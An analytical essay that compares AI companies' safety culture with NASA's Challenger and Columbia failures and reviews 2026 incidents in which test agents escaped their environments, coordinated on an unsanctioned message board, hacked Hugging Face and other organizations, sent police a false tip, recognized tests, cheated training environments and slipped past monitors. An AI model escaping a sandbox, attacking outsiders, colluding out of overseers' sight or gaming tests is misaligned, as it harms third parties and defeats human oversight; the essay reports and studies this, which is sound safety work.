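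There are innocent reasons for vagueness. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive common thresholds for misuse from expected harm, which they calculated for each type of attack as

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

Independent researchers found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number, and for cyberattacks they had to fill in many of the values from their own judgment. Given this difficulty, a company that offers no number is not necessarily avoiding one. However, OpenAI did set a numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is a full generation of improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

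The law may also encourage vagueness. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, so a company has a reason to avoid precise promises that it could break. It might do this on legal advice even if its view of its models is accurate.

If a developer turned down a free outside test that would not delay a release or expose any secrets, the refusal would be clear evidence of strategic ignorance, which was missing in the case of Columbia.

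### How AI models differ from shuttles

The formula for estimating risk from a clean record assumes that every trial carries the same risk. That assumption fits the shuttle, which flew many times with much the same joint, better than it fits AI models, which developers replace within months. If models can cause a catastrophe only above a certain level of skill, every model below that level will be safe, and their record will put no limit on the danger of the first model above it. Past releases are therefore weaker evidence of safety than past flights were, and a developer who relies on them makes a worse mistake than NASA did.

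Developers can reply that a single release amounts to millions of trials. If a model has answered a million varied requests without causing harm, its rate of harmful answers is probably below three in a million. That is useful evidence about ordinary failures, but at 100 million requests a week, the same limit allows 300 harmful answers a week. The limit also does not carry over to a more capable successor. Barkett and colleagues therefore recommend that developers produce new evidence of safety for each generation and treat earlier releases "as precedent rather than proof".

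Thiokol's engineers could measure O-ring erosion in thousandths of an inch, and they knew that the design allowed for none. AI developers have no comparable part to measure. They train a model and then find out what it does, so they often cannot tell whether a strange answer is an anomaly or normal behaviour. Barkett and colleagues accept that this weakens their comparison, but they think it makes the danger greater, because people cannot correct problems they are unable to detect.

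Oprea and Yuksel's experiment gives them some support, since the students' wishes seemed to affect their beliefs when they did not know how reliable the evidence was. But the reply also creates a difficulty for Barkett and colleagues, because if nobody can tell anomalies from normal behaviour, it will be very hard to show that a company has come to accept them as normal.

The booster engineers could not fire the same booster thousands of times, but AI developers can copy a model and test it as often as they like, much as NASA's software group could run its programs before a flight. However, a model may recognize the test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which correctly identified a test and decided against misbehaving. A model might also do badly on purpose to hide what it can do. Repeating a test will not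 help much if models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

Barkett and colleagues argue that knowing about Challenger will not prevent normalization at AI developers while the same organizational pressures remain, though they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. These developers employ large safety teams, and several are among the most prominent publishers of warnings about their own technology. NASA is one example in the paper's favour, since it had both the Rogers Commission's report and Vaughan's book when it lost Columbia. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from earlier disasters, similarly warns against treating a safety culture as something a company can install with predictable results.

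Bénabou's model suggests how open fear might still help. With the payoffs in the example of Ann and Ben, shared denial and shared realism are both possible only if the prior chance of bad news was below 25 percent. In a company where people expect bad news, denial may be less likely to take hold merely because colleagues share it. However, staff can be very worried about AI in general but think the next release is unlikely to be the dangerous one.

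### Telling learning from normalization

Barkett and colleagues concede that companies learning under difficult conditions might also loosen their policies and see public resignations. To distinguish learning from normalization, they propose comparing revisions of safety frameworks with the events around them. They expect a company that is learning to revise its framework after new safety evidence, such as a test result or an incident, and a company undergoing normalization to do so after competitors' moves, such as the release of a rival model. They also expect learning to refine or strengthen thresholds, and normalization to make the language more permissive.

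The direction of a change is a poor guide by itself, because a company may learn that one of its rules was stricter than necessary. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of the frameworks and found that three-quarters of the significant changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. It did not record what prompted each revision, which researchers would need to know to carry out the test.

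Researchers would also have to allow for coincidence, because competitors act often. If rivals' major releases came at random, on average once every two weeks, 88 percent of all 30-day periods would contain at least one. Most revisions would then come within 30 days after a competitor's release, even if the two were unconnected. Researchers could deal with this by comparing the weeks before a revision with ordinary weeks, and by deciding which events count before looking at the dates.

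Even if a company revised its safety policy because a rival released a model, the change would not necessarily reflect self-deception. Withholding a model prevents less harm when its dangerous capability is already widely available, so the company may have a sound reason for the revision.

The test also differs from Vaughan's account of normalization. NASA's booster engineers had no competitor to follow, and they accepted more erosion because the shuttles kept coming back. The closest equivalent at an AI company would be loosening a policy after a run of uneventful releases, when neither a new safety finding nor a rival's move explained the change. Policy changes that follow a competitor's move would be better evidence of production pressure than of normalization.

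A researcher could look for self-deception by comparing the evidence a company required to loosen a rule with the evidence it required to tighten one. A developer that removed a safeguard after one reassuring test but wanted several alarming results before adding one would be applying the same double standard as Thiokol's managers, whatever its rivals were doing.

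## What the public record of AI developers shows

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that AI models had broken into other organizations' computers during the companies' own safety tests. Both published accounts detailed enough for outsiders to work out when each warning first existed, who had it and how long it took to reach someone who could act. Outsiders can also compare successive versions of the companies' safety frameworks and read what departing staff have said. But the companies wrote the incident reports themselves, and no public inquiry has questioned their staff under oath the way the Rogers Commission questioned Thiokol's.

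### How long the warnings took

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran them in a closed environment, without the safeguards in customers' versions, so that the test would show their full ability. The models worked as agents, taking many steps without a person directing them. Some got out of the environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test.

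According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw earlier signs in late May, when it noticed an agent using an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to the message board and the cybersecurity test, but advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after a shared internal service failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They took the service offline, closed the routes they knew about, and let the tests resume on 7 July. Within about a day, the agents were back on the internet by another route, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

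In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a mistake in the set-up. The company later found a fourth case. In October it also told the Philadelphia police that a Claude model had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task had been to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

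| Warning | First existed (2026) | Where it was | What ended the delay | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents exchange messages and reach the internet | Late May | With an internal team | OpenAI blocks the test on 20 July | About 8 weeks |
| OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert | 27 June | With staff on call | Responders take the service offline on 5 July | 8 days |
| A Claude model attacks real systems | January | In test transcripts | Anthropic finds it in August | About 7 months |
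| Three other Claude models do the same | From April | In test transcripts | Anthropic stops its cyber tests on 23 July | 3 months or more |
| A Claude model sends the police a false tip | 18 July | In the police website's records, marked as spam | Anthropic tells the police on 7 October | 81 days |

The date in the last row comes from CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

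OpenAI's decision on 27 June is the closest parallel in these records to the decision made the night before the Challenger launch, because people received a warning, understood part of it and let the activity continue. They may have had a motive, since stopping the test would have lost them time and results. But OpenAI published their advice without explaining their reasons, so we cannot tell whether they held the alert to a stricter standard than they would have applied to good news. They may instead have thought that agents in a hacking test were supposed to behave like hackers.

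The repair in early July resembles Vaughan's account of how NASA handled O-ring damage. OpenAI's responders found a particular security hole, closed it and restarted the tests, although the agents were still as ready to look for holes as before. The incident also includes a clear case of structural secrecy. The staff on call had connected the message board with the test on 27 June, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the outage eight days later did not know the board existed. Nobody need have hidden it from them, because the staff on call had treated the matter as a question about a test, while the leaders treated it as a broken service.

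OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its public summary, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". The second wording admits fault, and it appeared in the document that more people would read.

The warnings at Anthropic reached nobody, so this was ignorance rather than self-deception. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and had found all three incidents by the next day, so it could evidently have looked sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had expanded its monitoring of internal AI agents but had generally checked only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact. The published record contains no sign that anyone preferred not to look, which would have made this strategic ignorance. An unexamined belief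 that the test environment was sealed is enough to explain the limited checking.

### A welcome explanation, and its correction

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developer intends. The models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that the real systems they encountered were part of the exercise, and the company took these statements as a guide to what the models believed. It also noted that its newest model had stopped on its own once it recognized that a target was real, and it expressed "cautious optimism".

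To test this explanation, the company's researchers took the run in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious program to a public software library. They showed separate copies of the model its evidence one piece at a time, without the preceding task, and these copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. The researchers also edited the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

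The first result resembles the double standard that Kunda found among coffee drinkers, since the same evidence looked weaker to a model when doubting it was useful. In the second, the attack hardly depended on the stated belief, which suggests that the belief was closer to an excuse than a reason. Anthropic's researchers found weak evidence that the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. We therefore can't say whether the model was deceiving itself in Mele's sense, which requires that it actually held the belief.

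On 9 September Anthropic withdrew its milder explanation of the incidents and attributed them partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. It was also much less reassured by the newest model's decision to stop. When researchers re-ran that model from various points in the record, it kept attacking in most runs, so the decision may have been luck.

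Anthropic's first reaction has two features of self-deception. The company accepted a welcome explanation based on statements from the system it was examining, and it treated a lucky escape as a good sign, as Dillon and Tinsley's volunteers did. But it took only 41 days to look for contrary evidence, find it and publish a less flattering account. At NASA, by contrast, each investigation of the O-rings ended with the agency accepting more damage. Anthropic's excuse is that it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, which is plausible because it published within a week of finding them.

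A better candidate for self-deception appears in the company's admission about how it trains its models. Much of this training takes place in environments, sets of tasks that reward a model for success. A model that can earn the reward by cheating may learn to cheat elsewhere. Automated monitors flagged faulty environments, but human reviewers dismissed some of these flags as false alarms and left the environments in use too long. By spring 2026 the company was creating environments faster than it could check them, so the reviewers had a motive to dismiss flags quickly. They may also have been tired of monitors that did raise many false alarms. An investigator could settle whether this was self-deception by counting how often the reviewers scrutinized a reassuring result as closely as a flag.

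The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the open internet for a cybersecurity test. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. This incident fits neither self-deception nor learning within a company. AISI had no product to launch and no investors to reassure, yet it misjudged what a model would do, much as the companies had. Some of the companies' mistakes can probably be explained without a commercial motive too.

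Outside investigators might eventually distinguish between these explanations, if the companies let them. OpenAI engaged the research organizations METR and Redwood Research but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of their work, describes about 1,200 agents using an unsanctioned channel that week. The period excluded May and June, when OpenAI's staff received the warnings. OpenAI published those earlier dates itself, which counts against the obvious suspicion that it was steering investigators away from an embarrassing question. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permits employees to share confidential information.

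### What the companies changed in their policies

Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework. Four revisions show the range of changes the companies have made. The last column lists events that came shortly before each revision but may not have caused it.

| Revision | Loosened | Tightened or clarified | Reason given | Safety findings and rivals' moves just before |
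|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three | Clearer capability thresholds | More flexibility after a year's experience | Minor lapses in following the first version; OpenAI released o1-preview |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion no longer a tracked danger; requirements adjustable if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Clearer criteria for which dangers to track | Focus on severe risks, and a changing industry | OpenAI found its models close to helping novices make known biological threats; Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro |
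| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Scope of the standard stated more exactly | Clarification | Anthropic was testing Claude Opus 4 for dangerous capabilities; OpenAI released o3 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Promise not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards withdrawn | Regular published risk reports | Competition and the lack of federal regulation | Anthropic reported new weaknesses in its models; OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex |

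Barkett and colleagues' test examines whether a company changed its policy after new safety evidence or after competitors' moves, and in which direction. The February 2026 revision is the best one to test this way, and it did follow new safety evidence. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported that its two latest models were more susceptible to harmful misuse in some settings, including small contributions to chemical weapons work, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). The company still considered the risk from the models' own actions low but not negligible.

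One would expect a company responding to that finding to tighten its policy, but Anthropic gave up its central restriction while publishing more about risk. The timing of OpenAI's release shows little, since rivals release models so often, but the stated reasons are more informative. TBPN Digest (2026) reported that Anthropic was scaling back core commitments, citing competitive pressure and the lack of federal regulation. The revision therefore fits what Barkett and colleagues call normalization.

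Anthropic's policy change is a poor example of self-deception. A company that had fooled itself would more likely have announced that the restriction had turned out to be unnecessary. Anthropic in effect said that the restriction no longer made sense if others carried on without it, which, right or wrong, is an open argument about risk. The change also doesn't match Vaughan's original idea of normalization of deviance, and is most simply described as a case of production pressure.

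The smaller revision of May 2025 is more suspicious. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. This resembles the way NASA adjusted its rule for turbine blades. But insiders with legitimate access are unusually hard to stop, and the company may have noticed that it had promised too much only when it had to keep the promise. To judge which explanation is right, one would need to know whether its security staff had wanted the change before a release depended on it.

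Before OpenAI's revision of April 2025, Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, criticized a post on its approach to safety that the company had published in March. He said the post rewrote the history of the company's cautious launch of GPT-2 in 2019. As Fortune (2025) summarized his argument, the post tilted OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Lund faced the same burden of proof at Thiokol. Brundage was interpreting a blog post, though, and not describing how the company had decided on any particular release.

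Coggins and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, examined what the revised framework requires of OpenAI. They sorted its provisions by whether they demand, encourage, discourage, allow or refuse an action, and compared the dangers it covers with a large catalogue of AI risks. They found that the framework calls for tests of only a small minority of those risks, encourages the release of systems with a "Medium" capability for severe harm (defined as more than 1,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage), and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous systems.

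OpenAI's pause in training in 2026 went further than any fixed promise that Coggins and colleagues could find in its framework, and a framework this permissive does not show that a company behaves badly. But it does affect what the record can reveal. Thiokol's managers had to explain away a failed joint because a written requirement stood in the way of the launch. A company whose policy leaves the decision to its leaders has less need to explain anything away. For example, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts thought the Hugging Face attack showed that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, at which the framework calls for safeguards during development as well as before release. A month later OpenAI said that its forthcoming Astra-class models "may have" such capabilities. That could be reluctance to accept bad news or ordinary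 caution about an untested claim.

### What staff say, and who is left to say it

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. This exchange is evidence of a disagreement about priorities.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left his company. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reported that he called OpenAI's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and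 that it slows down when needed. Robinson and OpenAI could both be right, since a company can pause after an attack and still have a culture in which people missed the signs of it.

One inference from Trivers's theory is that people whose job is to reassure outsiders will come to believe what they write, and that those who still doubt it will leave. Robinson had that job and was not convinced, but did leave, as the inference predicts. One resignation does not show whether OpenAI's remaining staff changed their minds or never had doubts.

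The people who leave and speak out are not a fair sample of a company's staff, because they tend to be among the most worried, can afford to leave, and are willing to lose friends or money by saying why. Those who stay include people who think the risk is small, people who think it is large but hope to reduce it from inside, and people who want to keep their pay. Journalists hear mostly from people who have left, while regulators hear mostly from those who stayed.

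Departures can make a company more confident without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that 20 of a company's 100 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 30 percent and the other 80 put it at 5 percent. The average is 10 percent. If half of the worried group resign, the average among those who remain is

(10 × 30 + 80 × 5) / 90 ≈ 7.8 percent.

If all 20 leave, it falls to 5 percent. An outsider who surveyed the staff before and after would see optimism spreading, although nobody had deceived themselves or anyone else.

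In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, urged safety-minded staff to quit. People who leave can speak more freely and no longer lend the company their reputation. But the experiments on dissent suggest that groups judge evidence better when someone present sincerely disagrees, and Bengio's advice would remove those people. How much a company would lose depends on how much influence they had, and Thiokol's two dissenters had very little.

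Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has stayed at the company. The Center for AI Safety reported that, around the time of Coxon's resignation, he publicly put the risk of human extinction from AI at more than 10 percent within a decade, while judging current models to be low-risk. This is hard to reconcile with a collective denial so complete that nobody senior could say such a thing, but it does not rule out a narrower kind. Someone can be frank about a danger some years away and still be too lenient in judging the model that the company wants to release this month, which is the judgment that affects what the company does next.

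### How much the counter-evidence weighs

The companies' best defence is that they told the public, though some of their disclosures were more voluntary than others. The two organizations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed that its models had broken in, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet. OpenAI had less choice, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, the day after it made the connection, but Fortune (2026) reported that executives elsewhere in the industry were still demanding details three days later. The full account came on 26 August.

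Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the October report that followed the false police tip, disclosed milder cases, including models that had worked around restrictions on real websites. Anthropic described the impact as minimal. That seems fair for the tip, because the website's filter marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. But the filter belonged to someone else, so Anthropic deserves little credit for the harmless outcome.

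Both companies also paused some of their work. Anthropic suspended cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, its higher-risk training. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations in October. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It also delayed the release of Astra, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026).

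These pauses were expensive, but they came after the harm. NASA stopped flying for 32 months after Challenger, but that isn't evidence that its managers had judged the O-rings soundly beforehand. Precautions that a company takes before anything has gone wrong are better evidence of sound judgment. Anthropic has taken several. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs that the model was learning to cheat. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10 percent of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. The same month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it announced that Mythos was too powerful to release widely. Altman dismissed such warnings as marketing.

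A company in denial would be unlikely to discard its own work because of an early sign, so the record is evidence against Anthropic as a whole refusing to see bad news in the spring of 2026. The company still had a large blind spot, because it was hardening its own systems while models were attacking outsiders from a partner's test environment. We also know of these precautions only because Anthropic chose to describe them in a post about its failures, and a company would probably remember the flags it acted on more readily than the ones it dismissed.

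OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have caught the agents more than a day before they entered Hugging Face. But the company had improved the system using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weak evidence that the system would catch the next one. Anthropic, by contrast, reported that one of its new monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also treated the model's claims to be in a simulation as true.

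### When models suspect a test

Anthropic acknowledged in September that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It has since added tests modelled on the incidents. In one of them, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of trials, while two newer models did something similar in about 30 percent. The lower rate suggests progress, but the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, and the company is cautious about predicting from this how they would act in a real system.

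The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 percent of cases. This could weaken the evidence from a passed test.

Suppose that a model would misbehave in 30 percent of situations in which it suspected nothing, and never when it suspected a test. (Both figures are invented for the example.) If it never suspected tests, the chance that it would pass 100 of them in a row would be 0.7^100, which is less than one in a thousand trillion. If it suspected 96 percent of them, it would misbehave in only 0.04 × 0.30 = 1.2 percent of trials, and the chance of a perfect record would be

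(1 − 0.012)^100 ≈ 0.30.

A dangerous model would thus pass all 100 tests almost one time in three. The real effect is probably smaller, because a model that considers the possibility of a test may not believe it or change its behaviour. Mythos 5, however, did harm while maintaining that nothing around it was real, so a similar model might behave worse in an obvious test than in ordinary use. Developers therefore can't correct their results by a fixed amount.

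This kind of uncertainty leaves room for motivated belief, as it seemed to for Oprea and Yuksel's students. Anthropic said in November that the model's suspicion of being in a simulation makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, but rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The company may have good reasons for that rating apart from the tests. One way to check for a double standard would be to compare how it treats failed and passed tests in which the model said it suspected a simulation.
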